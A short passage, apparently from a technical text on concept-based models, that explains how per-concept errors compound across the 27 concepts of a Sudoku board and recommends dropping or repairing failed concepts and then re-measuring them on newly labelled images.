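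How accurate each concept score must be depends on how many concepts a decision uses. If each of $m$ concepts is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^m$. For the 27 concepts of a Sudoku board in the benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, that chance is 24% with an error rate of 1% per concept and 56% with a rate of 3%. In their results, each detector was only a few percentage points less accurate at a lower image resolution, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

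The developer should drop the concepts that fail and retrain the class layer. If the task needs a failed concept, repairing it may be better. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) improves concept scores by combining a vision-language model's embedding space with a small number of expert labels. After either change, the developer should measure the concepts again on newly labelled images, because some concepts will have passed the first test by luck.
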